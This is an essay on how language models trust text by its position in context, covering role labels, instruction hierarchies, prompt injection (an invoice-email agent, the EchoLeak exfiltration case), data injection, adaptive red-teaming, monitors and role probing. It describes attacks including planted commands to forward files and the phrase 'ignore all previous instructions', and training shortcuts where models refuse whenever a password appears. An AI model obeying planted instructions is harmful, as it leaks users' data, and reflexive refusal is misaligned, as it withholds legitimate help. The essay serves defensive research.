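# Trusting text by its position in a language model's context, and what zero trust architecture suggests

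## How a model's context is put together, and what positional trust is

A large language model is a program that reads text and predicts how it continues. Companies build chatbots, search assistants and tools that automate office work on such models. In these products, the model receives text from several sources, including the company that runs the product, the user, web pages, files and other people's emails. Models give these texts different amounts of authority, largely according to their position in the input. Positional trust means granting text authority because of its position, without checking who wrote it or what it may cause.

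Computer networks once treated machines in a similar way. A computer inside the office network could reach other computers there because it was inside, and so could an intruder who got in. Zero trust architecture addresses this by granting access request by request, based on identity and policy rather than location. Whether this approach can help people who build language model products depends first on how a model's input is put together.

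### From separate messages to one sequence

A model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words that software has converted into numbers. Its context is all the text it reads before producing its next output, joined into one sequence of tokens. Apart from what it learned in training, the model has no other information. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, point out that editing the context changes the model's past: if someone deletes an earlier exchange, as far as the model can tell, it never happened.

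A chat window shows separate speakers. *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets* (2026) notes that typical users never see the structure underneath, which divides the context into labeled parts called roles. A role label is the set of special tokens that mark where a role begins and ends. The system role holds the system prompt, which contains standing instructions from the company that operates the product. Some providers add a developer role, ranked just below it, for programmers who build on the provider's model. The user role holds the user's requests, and the assistant role holds the model's earlier replies. The tool role holds whatever other programs return, such as search results or the text of a web page. Providers train their models to obey the system prompt, to follow the user within its limits, and to treat tool text as information. The formal rankings behind this training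 are called instruction hierarchies, and they differ somewhat between companies.

Roles began as a way to get a model to reply, and nobody designed them as a security measure. In 2020, as Ye and colleagues recount, people who wanted an answer from the early model GPT-3 typed the names of two speakers into their prompts, because a model trained on written dialogue would then continue with a reply. In 2022, ChatGPT turned these names into labels that software inserted. The tool label came later, for the results of simple function calls, and now covers nearly everything that reaches an agent from outside.

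The joining is mechanical. The sample code for Harmony, a software package published by OpenAI, creates a system message, a developer message and a user message as three separate objects, then turns them into one list of tokens, ready for the assistant's reply. In hosted services, users have no access to this step. According to Ye and colleagues, typing the characters of a role label into a chat box does not produce the label; the model may instead receive several ordinary tokens that spell it.

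### Agents, harnesses and an invoice

An agent is a language model that uses tools in a loop. The model only produces text. The harness, the software around the agent, builds the context, runs the tools and stores whatever later steps need. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) describe this loop in *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents*. At the start, the context holds only the system prompt, which contains guidelines for the agent's behavior and descriptions of the available tools. The harness appends the user's request and sends everything to the model. If the model's output is a tool call, the harness runs the tool, appends the result and sends the whole context back to the model. The loop ends when the model gives a final answer.

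Suppose that an employee asks an agent to pay the invoice that a printing company has sent to her inbox. The agent can read and forward mail, open the firm's files and make payments. It finds the email, which gives the amount, the due date and the bank details. But an attacker has got into the printing company's billing system and planted one more sentence in the email, asking the reader to forward a set of internal files to an outside address. When the agent has to decide what to do next, the model's context looks roughly like this, with the role labels in italics:

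> *system message begins* · the firm's rules for the agent, descriptions of the mail, file and payment tools · *system message ends* · *user message begins* · the request to pay the invoice · *user message ends* · *assistant message begins* · a call to the mail tool · *assistant message ends* · *tool message begins* · sender, subject, amount, bank details, planted sentence · *tool message ends* · *assistant message begins*

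The model's next token follows the last label. A real tool message would be much longer, and the planted sentence would be a small part of it.

The exact layout varies. *When Context Gets Root* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares the main providers' interfaces. One of OpenAI's interfaces returns tool results in a tool message, while Anthropic's puts them in marked blocks inside a user message. *A Language for Describing Agentic LLM Contexts* (2026), which offers a notation for writing down contexts, lists tool results under both the user and tool roles.

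### Three questions under one label

A system that trusts text by its position uses the role label to decide three separate things: which role the text is in, who wrote it, and what its author is entitled to make happen. In the invoice case, the text's role doesn't correctly indicate who wrote it or what that author is entitled to make happen.

| Text in the context | Role | Author | What the author is entitled to cause |
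|---|---|---|---|
| Rules for the agent | system | the firm | limits on everything the agent does |
| Request to pay | user | the employee | a payment she has the right to make |
| Sender field | tool | the mail service | identification of the sending account |
| Amount and bank details | tool | the printing company | the filling-in of this one payment |
| Planted sentence | tool | the attacker | nothing |

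The sender field, the bank details and the planted sentence all sit in the tool role, but they have three authors with very different rights. Text that no user wrote can also end up in the user role. When one agent hands a job to another, for example, He and colleagues found that the harness presents the request to the receiving agent as a user message. They argue that agent defenses rest on the flawed assumption that role labels reflect provenance, the record of where text came from and what it passed through.

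Knowing the author would not be enough either. Even if the printing company could prove that it wrote every word of the email, it would have no right to the firm's internal files, because the employee's request entitles it only to payment.

In *Same Payload, Different Channel*, Syed and Yasaei (2026) measured the effect of location alone, using 98 test cases in which the malicious text stayed byte-for-byte identical while its location changed. They ran the cases on ten open-weight models. In the five models whose makers advertise tool use as a main aim of training, the attack success rate (the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's goal) was 53.3 percent when the text was in a tool's description and 6.7 percent when it was in a tool's output. Nine of the ten models showed a gap in the same direction. Yet the person who writes a tool's description may be as much a stranger to the user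 as the person who writes a web page. The models date from 2024 and 2025 and the tools were simulated, so the rates are weak evidence about today's leading products, but the eightfold difference between the two locations is harder to dismiss.

In *Position, Role or Label?*, Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) observe that a source normally fixes three aspects of its text's place at once: how early the text comes in the sequence, which role carries it, and what wording introduces it, such as a heading that presents a passage as the operator's policy. They tested these separately on 14 open-weight models. Order alone mattered a good deal. When two conflicting lines were in the same message, 72 to 95 percent of the replies that followed either line followed the first.

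### Authority to command and authority to be believed

Text can influence an agent in two ways. It has authority to command if the agent follows instructions in it, and authority to be believed if the agent relies on it as fact while carrying out someone else's request. Providers want models to get facts from tool results without following instructions in them. The agent has to believe the bank details in the invoice email for them to be useful, but the planted sentence is dangerous only if the agent obeys it.

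Choi and colleagues give the distinction a formal shape. Write *I* for the instructions in a context, *T* for data that a tool generates itself, such as the sender field of an email, *U* for data that outsiders control, such as the body of the email, and *A* for text that an attacker has placed inside *U*. In instruction injection the model's response is nearly what it would be if *A* belonged to the instructions:

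> Output(*I*, *T*, *U* + *A*) ≈ Output(*I* + *A*, *T*, *U*)

In agent data injection, the attack that Choi and colleagues introduce, the response is nearly what it would be if *A* belonged to the trusted data:

> Output(*I*, *T*, *U* + *A*) ≈ Output(*I*, *T* + *A*, *U*)

In data injection, the agent continues the user's task but uses the attacker's data. For example, the model might mistake a line in an email's body for the real sender field. Against state-of-the-art agent defenses, instruction injection succeeded in 0.0 to 0.7 percent of attempts, while data injection succeeded in up to 50 percent. Those defenses are designed to stop the model from treating data as instructions, so they miss attacks that only make it accept false data.

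It is less clear how much more a model believes a text because it has the tool role. Bronder (2026), in *Does a Tool Result Carry More Authority Than Plain Text?*, asked Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 for the color code of a named item, planted a wrong code in the context, and allowed the model to abstain. The model adopted the wrong code in 14 of 24 trials when it was in a tool result, and in none of 22 when it was in an earlier assistant message. In a repeat four days later, the counts were 7 of 24 and 0 of 24. The model still adopted the wrong code in 15 of 24 trials when metadata marked the tool record as unchecked.

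Bronder's last experiment weakens the case that this is positional trust in the tool role. The user told the model in advance to expect two records, one through the tool and one as ordinary text. The model adopted the wrong code from the ordinary text in 60 of 60 trials and from the tool result in 57 of 60, so it accepted an announced record even without a tool label. It also had no evidence against the planted codes, so adopting them was arguably a sensible reading of the task. In a separate run, the model had a reliable tool for checking the code. It used the tool every time and adopted no wrong code in 96 trials. The work covers only one model and one artificial exercise.

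### Prompt injection and the EchoLeak case

Prompt injection is an attack that gets a model to follow instructions in text from a source with no authority to give them. The programmer Simon Willison, who has written many posts on the subject, describes it as an attack on applications built on top of language models. That description fits, because the model's output moves files or money only through the software around it. Security researchers call the attack indirect prompt injection when the attacker's text arrives in material that the application retrieves, as the planted sentence does.

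EchoLeak was a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot, a widely used assistant that answers employees' questions from their organization's mail, files and chats. Security researchers at Aim Labs found it, and Ravia (2025) gives their account in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*. When an employee asks Copilot a question, the software searches for relevant documents and puts them into the model's context. An attacker outside the organization could send the employee an email containing instructions for Copilot. If a later question led the software to retrieve that email, its text entered the context alongside confidential material, and the instructions could make Copilot produce an answer that sent some of this material to the attacker. The employee did not have to click on anything. The email also got past Microsoft's classifier for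 detecting prompt injection. Ravia notes that such messages are inherently hard to detect because their instructions can easily pass for instructions to the human recipient.

Ravia calls the pattern "LLM scope violation": instructions from an untrusted input make the model draw on trusted data in its context without the user's consent. Reading the email was part of Copilot's job, so the fault lies in what the outsider's text could make Copilot do.

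According to *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025), the flaw was reported to Microsoft in January 2025, fixed on Microsoft's servers in May and publicly disclosed on June 11. Microsoft confirmed that it had affected no customers. The flaw is listed as CVE-2025-32711 in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities, and its entry in the GCVE database (2025) gives two severity scores out of 10: 9.3 from Microsoft and 7.5 from the US standards institute NIST. The scores differ partly because Microsoft counted the flaw as reaching beyond the authority of the vulnerable component and NIST did not.

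Willison (2025), commenting on Ravia's report, says EchoLeak belongs to a family of attacks that had already affected a dozen products. Any system is at risk if it combines access to private data, exposure to an attacker's text and a way to send data out, as the invoice agent does. Fixing one product's flaw does not remove this combination. In June 2026, Microsoft's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026) reported another command injection flaw in Copilot that could disclose information to an unauthorized attacker.

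### Why the agent cannot ignore its email

Making the agent ignore everything in emails would stop the planted sentence from working, but it would also leave the invoice unpaid, since the amount and bank details appear nowhere else in the context. Reddy and Gujral describe the same problem with Copilot. Microsoft reportedly added options that keep Copilot from using external communications in certain contexts. Reddy and Gujral welcome the boundary this restores but concede that it "reduces functionality", because Copilot may then miss relevant information.

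A milder rule would let the agent use the facts in an email and disregard the instructions. *Composable Trust for Language Models* (Shkolnikov, 2026) proposes a similar principle, that a lower-trust source may inform an answer but not override a higher-trust one. The milder rule handles the planted sentence well enough, but it is harder to apply to the rest of the email. An invoice is itself an instruction to pay a certain sum into a certain account by a certain day, and the employee wants the agent to follow it.

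False information in the email can also do damage. If the attacker had left out the planted sentence and instead changed the account number, the agent could have obeyed only the employee and still sent the money to the wrong place. A workable permission would have to be narrower than the tool label can express. It would let the email supply the amount and the account for this one payment, provided the account matches the one the firm has on file, but would not let the email cause anything else.

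## How instruction hierarchies assign authority, and how well models follow them

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) sets out the instruction hierarchy that the company wants its models to follow. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models (2026) contains a looser one.

### OpenAI's order of authority

OpenAI gives every instruction a level, and an instruction at a higher level overrides conflicting ones below it.

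| Level | Where the instructions come from | What can override them |
|---|---|---|
| Root | OpenAI's published rules and detailed policies | nothing |
| System | OpenAI, through its rules or a system message | root |
| Developer | the programmers who build on the model, plus some defaults | root, system |
| User | the person making the request, plus some defaults | root, system, developer |
| Guideline | OpenAI's defaults on matters such as style | any level above, even by implication |
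| No authority | tool results, the model's own messages, quoted text, images, files | not applicable: they count as information |

In OpenAI's usage, only OpenAI writes system messages, so the firm's rules in the invoice case would go into a developer message. When two messages at the same level conflict, the later one takes precedence. But when conflicting instructions appeared in the same message, the open-weight models that Laddha and colleagues tested tended to follow the earlier one.

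The model also has to consider the intent behind instructions. If a developer gives a sales bot a catalog of cars and prices without explicitly forbidding it to sell a car for a dollar, OpenAI still expects the model to refuse a customer who demands that price. OpenAI acknowledges that its production models do not yet fully behave as the document describes. Its *Model Release Notes* (2026) list no change to the order of authority in the entries for the December 2025 and August 2026 revisions.

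Quoted text has the lowest level of authority, which is none, whatever the role of the message it appears in. Quotation marks, JSON, XML and a special block for untrusted text all count as quoting. In one of OpenAI's examples, a developer pastes a blog comment between quotation marks and asks the model whether it is spam. The comment advertises a cryptocurrency and includes a note to language models that it is definitely not spam. The model should classify it as spam anyway. OpenAI warns developers that without such marks, it can be extremely difficult for a model to distinguish planted instructions from the developer's own. Quoting makes positional trust more fine-grained, because the model judges text by its formatting as well as its role, but it doesn't identify who wrote the text.

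### How a user lends authority to a document

Software projects often contain a file of instructions for coding agents, and a user who asks for a new feature expects the agent to follow it. OpenAI therefore lets users and developers delegate authority to text that has none by default. They can do this explicitly, or implicitly by making a request that only makes sense if the agent follows the text. OpenAI added implicit delegation in October 2025, on the condition that it fits the user's intent and avoids unintended side effects.

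The model has to judge how far the delegation reaches. It should ignore instructions in tool results that are unrelated to the task, and follow low-risk ones that the user clearly intended. If an instruction might be intended but could do serious damage, the model should ask. Otherwise it should make its best guess and state its assumption prominently in the answer. OpenAI wants the model to consider which tool call produced the text and how much the user probably knows about that text. An instruction file in the project's own directory deserves more trust than a stray text file in a downloads folder, and a random web page deserves none.

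All three texts would arrive in the tool role. OpenAI is asking the model to make distinctions that the role label cannot express, using clues such as file names and tool descriptions.

Kariyappa and Suh (2026), in *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks*, describe an email whose role depends on what the user asks for. A system prompt forbids sharing project details with outsiders, and an outsider's email asks when the next model will be released. If the user wants a summary of new mail, the agent only has to report the email. If the user wants the agent to respond to new mail, the email becomes a request to deal with, and answering it in full would break the system prompt's rule. A label attached to the email when it arrived therefore could not determine which role it has.

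Delegation can also go wrong after the user has granted it. In another of OpenAI's examples, a user tells the agent to apply the security procedures on the company's internal wiki, but an attacker has altered the page so that it also tells readers to switch off two-factor authentication and give outside accounts administrative access. The agent should stop and ask the user to confirm. This works if the agent notices that the instructions look odd for an IT department. A smaller change, such as one wrong digit in an account number, would be much harder to notice.

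### Anthropic's looser ranking, and a conflict about homework

Anthropic's constitution ranks people and organizations instead of messages. It calls them principals, meaning the parties whose instructions Claude should give weight to: Anthropic, the operators who build products on Claude, and the users. Claude should trust them in roughly that order, but users have some protections that an operator cannot remove, and an operator who asks for something clearly harmful loses trust. Emails, search results and tool outputs are not principals, and Claude should treat instructions in them as information.

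In one of OpenAI's examples, a developer sets up a math tutor for a ninth-grade class and tells the model to give hints, never the full solution. A student then tells the model to ignore all previous instructions and solve the problem. Under OpenAI's Model Spec, the developer outranks the user, so the model keeps giving hints. Anthropic's constitution leads to the same result by a different argument. Operators may restrict what Claude does if there is plausibly a legitimate business reason, and a tutoring company obviously has one.

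The difference would show if the developer's instruction were harmful to the student. OpenAI relies on fixed rules that outrank the developer, such as a ban on contributing to direct physical harm. Anthropic has a few absolute prohibitions too, but it also lets the content of an operator's instruction reduce Claude's trust in that operator. An operator may limit the help Claude gives but may not turn Claude against the user's basic interests. Taking content into account makes the ranking more sensible in unforeseen cases but harder to test, because a grader can no longer determine the right answer from the role labels.

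### Training the order into a model

Wallace, Xiao and colleagues (2024) introduced the instruction hierarchy as a training target in *The Instruction Hierarchy*. They ranked system messages first, then user messages, then tool outputs, and generated two kinds of artificial training examples. For compatible instructions, they split a compound request into parts, spread the parts over several roles, and trained the model to give the answer it would have given to the whole request. For conflicting instructions, they trained the model to answer as if it had never seen the lower-ranked one. As a simplification, they treated every instruction in web pages and tool results as one to ignore.

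OpenAI's more recent method replaces fixed examples with an opponent. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, describe a training set for reinforcement learning, in which a model produces responses, receives a score for each, and becomes more likely to produce the high-scoring kind. It works as follows:

1. A language model writes a task. The task has a high-priority instruction, such as never to reveal a certain PIN, and an empty slot for a lower-priority message. It comes with a short Python program that checks whether a response obeys the high-priority instruction.
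2. A second model, which has no safety guardrails, acts as the attacker. It writes a message for the slot, tries it on the current version of the model in training, sees whether it worked, and revises it until its budget of attempts runs out.
3. The model in training answers the finished conversation several times. The Python program scores each answer, and the training step reinforces the ones that passed.

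The attacker's weights never change, but its attacks get harder because it tests them on an opponent that keeps improving. The checking program depends only on the high-priority instruction, so the correct response stays the same no matter who writes the lower-priority message or how good its reasons are. The reward therefore trains the model to trust messages according to their role.

A model can earn such rewards through shortcuts, such as refusing whenever a password comes up. Guo and colleagues added harmless tasks that look forbidden, such as repeating a password that the system message describes as not confidential, and counted refusals as failures. When they left these tasks out, the model's safety score rose slightly, from 0.957 to 0.974, while its helpfulness score fell from 0.773 to 0.613.

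They applied the full method to GPT-5-Mini, one of OpenAI's smaller models. The scores below are percentages, and higher is better.

| Test | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Average of 16 hierarchy benchmarks | 84.1 | 94.1 |
| Conflicts between developer and user | 83 | 95 |
| Conflicts between system and developer | 86 | 86 |
| OpenAI's internal prompt injection test | 44 | 100 |
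| CyberSecEval 2, a published security benchmark | 88 | 91 |
| Chat answers preferred to those of the older model o1 | 71 | 66 |

The model also improved on tasks it wasn't trained on, with modest drawbacks. Of the two tests that involve prompt injection, it made no errors on OpenAI's internal one but failed 9 percent of CyberSecEval 2. It got no better at handling conflicts between the top two roles.

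### What a rule about conflicts leaves open

Guo and colleagues state their rule formally. Start with the set of all possible responses, *B*₀. Go through the roles from the highest priority to the lowest. Each role *i* asks for responses in some set *Cᵢ*, and the model narrows its options accordingly, unless that would leave none:

> *Bᵢ* = *Bᵢ*₋₁ ∩ *Cᵢ* if this set is not empty; otherwise *Bᵢ* = *Bᵢ*₋₁

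Under the formula, a model follows lower-priority instructions whenever they are compatible with the higher-priority ones. This works well for a user's request under a developer's rules, but less well for the invoice email. Suppose the firm's rules don't mention forwarding files. The employee asks the agent to pay the printing company, and the planted sentence is an instruction to forward some files. The agent can do both, so if the formula is read literally, it should forward the files.

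OpenAI doesn't intend that, and its Model Spec prevents it by giving tool results no authority to begin with. Kariyappa and Suh instead broaden the definition of conflict, so that an action conflicts with a higher instruction if it falls outside the scope that the higher-ranking parties authorized, even if none of them mentioned it. Both solutions require the model to work out what the user's request covers, which it can't learn from a ranking of roles.

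The training tasks in *IH-Challenge* check explicit rules, such as a banned word or a secret number, because a short program must be able to grade them. They do not directly teach a model to recognize the scope of a request. The large gain on the internal prompt injection test suggests that the training partly generalized to this skill, though it is hard to say how far.

### Compliance when nobody is attacking

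Hierarchies can fail without any hostile text. *Control Illusion* (Geng and colleagues, 2025) tested models with simple, conflicting instructions, such as to answer in English in the system message and in French in the user message. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (Zeng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) repeated this test on three open-weight models, two from Meta's Llama 3.1 family and one from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family. The answers followed the system message in 4 to 18 percent of the conflicts, depending on the model and the wording.

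Another part of the test puts both instructions into the user message and gives each a social cue, such as saying that the chief executive requires one and an intern the other. The same three models followed the instruction from the more authoritative source in 31 to 61 percent of cases. A claim about rank, which anyone can type, affected the models more than the system role did. Telling the models in the system message that they must always follow the constraint raised compliance from 4.9 to 31.7 percent in one setting of the largest model, but only from 6.6 to 10.8 percent in the corresponding setting of the smallest Llama.

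These models date from 2024, and the figures provide little evidence about current commercial products, whose makers train heavily for the hierarchy. But they do show that when that training is weak, the role label alone has little effect, and the models treat the two messages as requests of similar standing. Zeng and colleagues also found that the models were able to comply, raising compliance to as much as 92 percent by strengthening the system message's influence inside the network as it processed the prompt.

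Newer models do well with two levels of authority and much worse with many. In *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) argue that a handful of roles cannot represent all the sources an agent deals with, such as administrators and ordinary members of a group chat, or several instruction files in one software project. They tag each instruction with a privilege number and tell the model that the lower number takes priority. Their benchmark has 853 tasks. In the coding half, the model must write a working program while resolving conflicts among 12 style instructions, such as whether to indent with tabs or spaces. These instructions have up to 12 levels of privilege, and none is disguised or malicious.

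The best model, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, passed 42.7 percent of the tasks. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 passed 39.4 percent, although OpenAI had reported more than 99 percent for GPT-5 on tests with two levels. A model fails a task if it misses a single instruction, and tasks in the half of the benchmark that covers general instructions have about 13 on average. A model that got each one right 93 percent of the time, independently of the others, would pass only 39 percent of such tasks. The results therefore show that these models make enough mistakes to fail most long tasks, not that they usually obey the wrong instruction. For an agent that has to get every step right, the pass rate may be a more useful measure than accuracy on individual instructions.

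Zhang and colleagues held the number of instructions to satisfy constant and went from 6 levels without conflicts to 12 levels with up to 11 conflicts. Accuracy fell by 7 to 24 percentage points, depending on the model. Because levels and conflicts increased together, the experiment can't separate their effects. On the coding tasks, GPT-5.4 improved from 15.5 percent with no reasoning before the answer to 60.9 percent at the high reasoning setting.

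The models were also sensitive to details that should not matter. In a version where higher numbers win, the researchers changed the numbers slightly but kept their order. A program that compared the numbers would give the same ranking every time, but for five of the six models tested, at least 8 percent of the tasks switched between pass and fail. Some of this may be ordinary variation between runs.

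### Where compliance breaks down

To find out why a model gives a wrong answer, Kariyappa and Suh divide its task into three stages: identifying the relevant instructions in its context, resolving the conflict between them, and writing a response that carries out the decision. They used models whose written reasoning they could read, and assigned each failure to the first stage that went wrong. The diagnosis is approximate because, as they acknowledge, written reasoning is an imperfect record of what happens inside a model.

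To test the effect of conversation length, they inserted zero, four or eight harmless exchanges between a system message and a later user message known to conflict with it. Failures generally became more frequent as the gap grew, most clearly for rules about the form of the answer. In its failures with no gap, the open-weight model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B mostly found both instructions but ranked them wrongly. With longer gaps, it increasingly failed to mention the system instruction in its reasoning at all.

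Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a different weakness in the safety tests, where the system message protects a secret: it failed mainly at the last stage, when writing the response. In one recorded failure of this type, a user asked for the system instructions as pseudocode. The model's reasoning applied the hierarchy correctly and included the rule that the response must not contain the secret access code, but the pseudocode in the response still contained it.

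In a small experiment by Kariyappa and Suh, Google's Gemma-4-31B-IT recognized conflicts between instructions but often failed to follow the higher-priority one. The system prompt told the model to answer only in English, and the last user message asked for a French version of the previous answer. The model stuck to English in 61.7 percent of trials when one exchange separated the two instructions, and in none when eight did. Yet when asked whether the last message conflicted with a higher-priority instruction, it answered with near-perfect accuracy at every distance.

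They used this finding to build two monitors. One runs alongside the main response, checks the input for conflicts, and restarts the response with a warning if it finds any. The other reads the draft answer and has the model rewrite it if it breaks a higher-priority rule. The second did better on the fixed rule-following tests, where it removed 81 to 99 percent of the failures in three models, but it added 48 percent to the median response time, compared with 17 percent for the first. Both monitors use the same model as the main response, so neither is an independent check.

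### What a system prompt changes

When an agent misbehaves, a company often starts by adding a stricter line to the system prompt. In *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026) examined the effect of such lines by giving 13 models the same safe and unsafe requests under eight kinds of system prompt, including some that favor refusing, some that favor direct answers, and some that tell the model to distrust quoted text. A model that refuses more unsafe requests may have become better at recognizing them, or it may be refusing more of everything.

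Signal detection theory, a method from psychology, separates the two. Let *H* be the share of unsafe requests that the model refuses, *F* the share of safe requests that it refuses, and *z* the function that converts a share into a position on the standard normal curve. Then

> *d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)
>
> *c* = −½ [*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)]

*d′* measures how well the model tells unsafe requests from safe ones, and *c* measures its general reluctance to refuse. The kind of system prompt accounted for about 8 percent of the otherwise unexplained variation in *d′* and 29 percent of that in *c*. The average *c* was 0.302 with prompts that favored refusing and 0.553 with prompts that favored answering. With *d′* held at 2.3, a typical value in the study, switching from prompts that favored answering to prompts that favored refusing would raise refusals of unsafe requests from about 72 to 80 percent,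 and refusals of safe ones from about 4 to 7 percent. Clearer wording also made models refuse more without reliably improving *d′*.

The study tested recent commercial models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, on only 28 to 30 requests each, so the results rest mostly on ten open-weight models. It measured refusals of dangerous requests rather than responses to instructions planted in emails, which are a different problem. If the pattern carries over, a firm's agent that is told to be suspicious of emails would disregard more of their contents, including some of the bank details it needs.

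### Fixed tests and attackers who adapt

The trained GPT-5-Mini scored 100 percent on OpenAI's internal prompt injection test, which uses a fixed set of attacks. Guo and colleagues also hired 127 remote workers across the United States, with qualifications from high school diplomas to doctorates, to attack the model and revise their attempts as they went. They offered a shared bounty, usually $510, for breaking a given kind of task on a given model.

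| Model under attack | Average attempts per task | Tasks in which the attack succeeded | Success per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Mini | 33 | 36.2% | 1.5% |
| GPT-5-Mini after training | 52 | 11.7% | 0.4% |
| The trained model with an output monitor | 43 | 7.1% | 0.2% |

Training cut the success rate by two thirds even though people tried harder, but attackers still broke a model that had a perfect score on the internal test. The tests differ in their targets as well as in adaptation. The workers attacked rules such as keeping a PIN secret, while the attacks in the internal test are meant to make an agent do things like send harmful emails. The 11.7 percent success rate may also understate what a group can do. There were 19 kinds of task and 265 tasks for the trained model, so each task appears to be one person's effort at one kind. The share of the 19 kinds that at least one person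 broke could be much higher.

Guo and colleagues also trained a model to adapt its attacks. They reversed the reward and trained a version of GPT-5 without safety guardrails to attack the finished model. The attacker's success rate started low and rose during training. A monitor on the finished model's output slowed this rise, though it had seemed almost useless for that model in tests with fixed attacks, so such tests can underrate a protection as well as overrate it.

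The most thorough demonstration comes from researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other institutions. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defenses against prompt injection and jailbreaks, which are attempts by users to get a model to break its safety rules. Most of the defenses' designers had reported attack success rates near zero, but they had used attacks that weren't tailored to their defenses. The researchers tailored their attacks to each defense, using automated search, reinforcement learning and attacks devised by people, and succeeded more than 90 percent of the time against most of the 12. They had generous budgets, though, and a real attacker might get fewer tries before somebody noticed.

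Kariyappa and Suh's monitors were also less effective against adaptive attacks. On GPT-5.3, the best monitor removed 86 percent of the failures in the fixed tests. Against an attacker that could revise its message up to eight times, the best reduction was 45 percent. The fixed and adaptive tests used different tasks, so adaptation may not explain the whole difference. In most of the attacks that still succeeded against the input monitor, the monitor had detected the conflict and issued its warning, but the model complied with the attack anyway.

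If a model fails on a fixed benchmark of conflicting instructions, that is enough to show it has a weakness, without testing it against a cleverer attacker. Because every model gets the same cases, a fixed benchmark is also useful for comparing models, detecting when a new version has become worse, and measuring the effect of one factor at a time, as in the experiments on conversation length.

A perfect score is harder to interpret. If a model withstands 1,000 independent attacks drawn at random from some population, its true failure rate on that population is probably below 0.3 percent, at 95 percent confidence. But real attackers look for the attacks that work and repeat them. They can also use attacks invented after the benchmark was assembled, or forms of attack that it left out. *Seeing Through Conflicts* (2026) points out that earlier work on hierarchies studied conflicting instructions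 only in text, not in images. An attacker could place such instructions in a scanned invoice.

An attacker can also overcome a low success rate by making many attempts. At the trained GPT-5-Mini's rate of 0.4 percent per attempt, an attacker who sent one email to each of 1,000 firms' agents could expect about four to work. If an agent opens every message in an inbox, outsiders can make as many attempts as they like.

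## How models recognize who is speaking

A model that ignores a command planted in an email may register that the command is in the tool role, which has no authority, or it may have learned from similar commands in training to refuse them. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Illusion of Role Separation* that the usual tests can't show which explanation is right, because the malicious text appears only in the less trusted role in both training and testing. A model that relies on the role should also resist new kinds of attack, while one that relies on familiar patterns may not.

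Since outsiders can't produce special tokens, a model could find the role of any passage by looking back to the last special token and reading the role name beside it. Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs*, note that a network with only two layers could carry out this rule. Ordinary training doesn't force a model to learn it, though, because guessing the role from the writing works about as well in ordinary conversations, where short requests come from users and blocks of structured data come from tools. The two methods disagree only when text typical of one role appears in another's place, as the planted sentence does.

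### Measuring roles inside the network

As a model processes a token, each layer of the network produces a long list of numbers called the hidden state, which encodes what the model has computed so far about that token and the text before it. A linear probe is a simple classifier that predicts some property from weighted sums of these numbers. Ye and colleagues trained probes to predict a token's role. If *hₜ* is the hidden state at token *t*, the probe outputs

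> P(role | *hₜ*)

for each of five roles: system, user, assistant, tool, and reasoning, which is the private working that many models write before an answer. The five scores add up to 1. A token with a user score of 0.8 has a hidden state that looks, to the probe, 80 percent likely to belong to user text.

The choice of training text is important because, in real conversations, text with the user label also reads like something a user would write. A probe trained on such text could score well by detecting questions and requests rather than any effect of the label. Ye and colleagues therefore took 250 passages of web text that belonged to no role and wrapped each one in all five role labels in turn. The words were identical under every label, so only the label's effect on the hidden states could help the probe. They also used filler text to stop the probe from inferring the role from a passage's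 position.

They accepted a probe only if it could also identify the roles in real, correctly labeled conversations that were not in its training data. In such conversations the style of the text matches its role label, so this check may favor probes that respond to style.

### When style and label disagree

Ye and colleagues started with a single conversation about growing tomatoes with OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-20b. The model's reasoning had an average reasoning score of 85 percent on their probe. The score was 83 percent when they removed all the labels and 85 percent when they put the whole conversation into one user message. The probe had learned only from labels, yet it responded to the style of the text when the label was missing or wrong.

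They then put 200 conversations between people and chatbots into the tool role in four open-weight models. The table gives average scores, in percent, for the text users had written.

| Model | User score, user label | User score, tool label | Tool score, tool label |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 100 | 88 | 9 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 88 | 85 | 10 |
| Nemotron-3-Nano | 88 | 79 | 18 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 84 | 76 | 20 |

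The user score fell by only 3 to 12 points under the tool label. It would have fallen close to zero if the label alone determined it. Ye and colleagues conclude that labels and style contribute to the same internal signal, and that style contributes more. However, the experiment moved whole conversations, so the back-and-forth between the speakers may have helped keep the user score high. The confusion was milder in a separate set of 100 attacks, where commands hidden in web pages had an average user score of 51 percent and a tool score of 33 percent.

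For the system role, position had the strongest effect. Ye and colleagues removed the labels from 200 conversations, shuffled the turns, and inserted a correctly labeled system prompt 100 tokens into the text. Unlabeled text at the start had a system score near 100 percent, and the score fell steadily from there. The real system prompt scored about 5 percent. Earlier researchers had observed that system prompts lose influence as they get longer, and this effect of position may be the reason. However, the test covered only gpt-oss-20b, and companies differ in how they train models to use system prompts.

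### Scores that predict successful attacks

To see whether these scores matter for behavior, Ye and colleagues attacked an agent running on gpt-oss-20b. The agent's task was to summarize a web page that contained a hidden command to send a file of secrets to an outside server. The researchers kept the command the same and varied the text around it across 212 versions, some of which stated that the command came from the user, the assistant or a tool. They measured the user score of the command alone, then recorded whether the agent obeyed.

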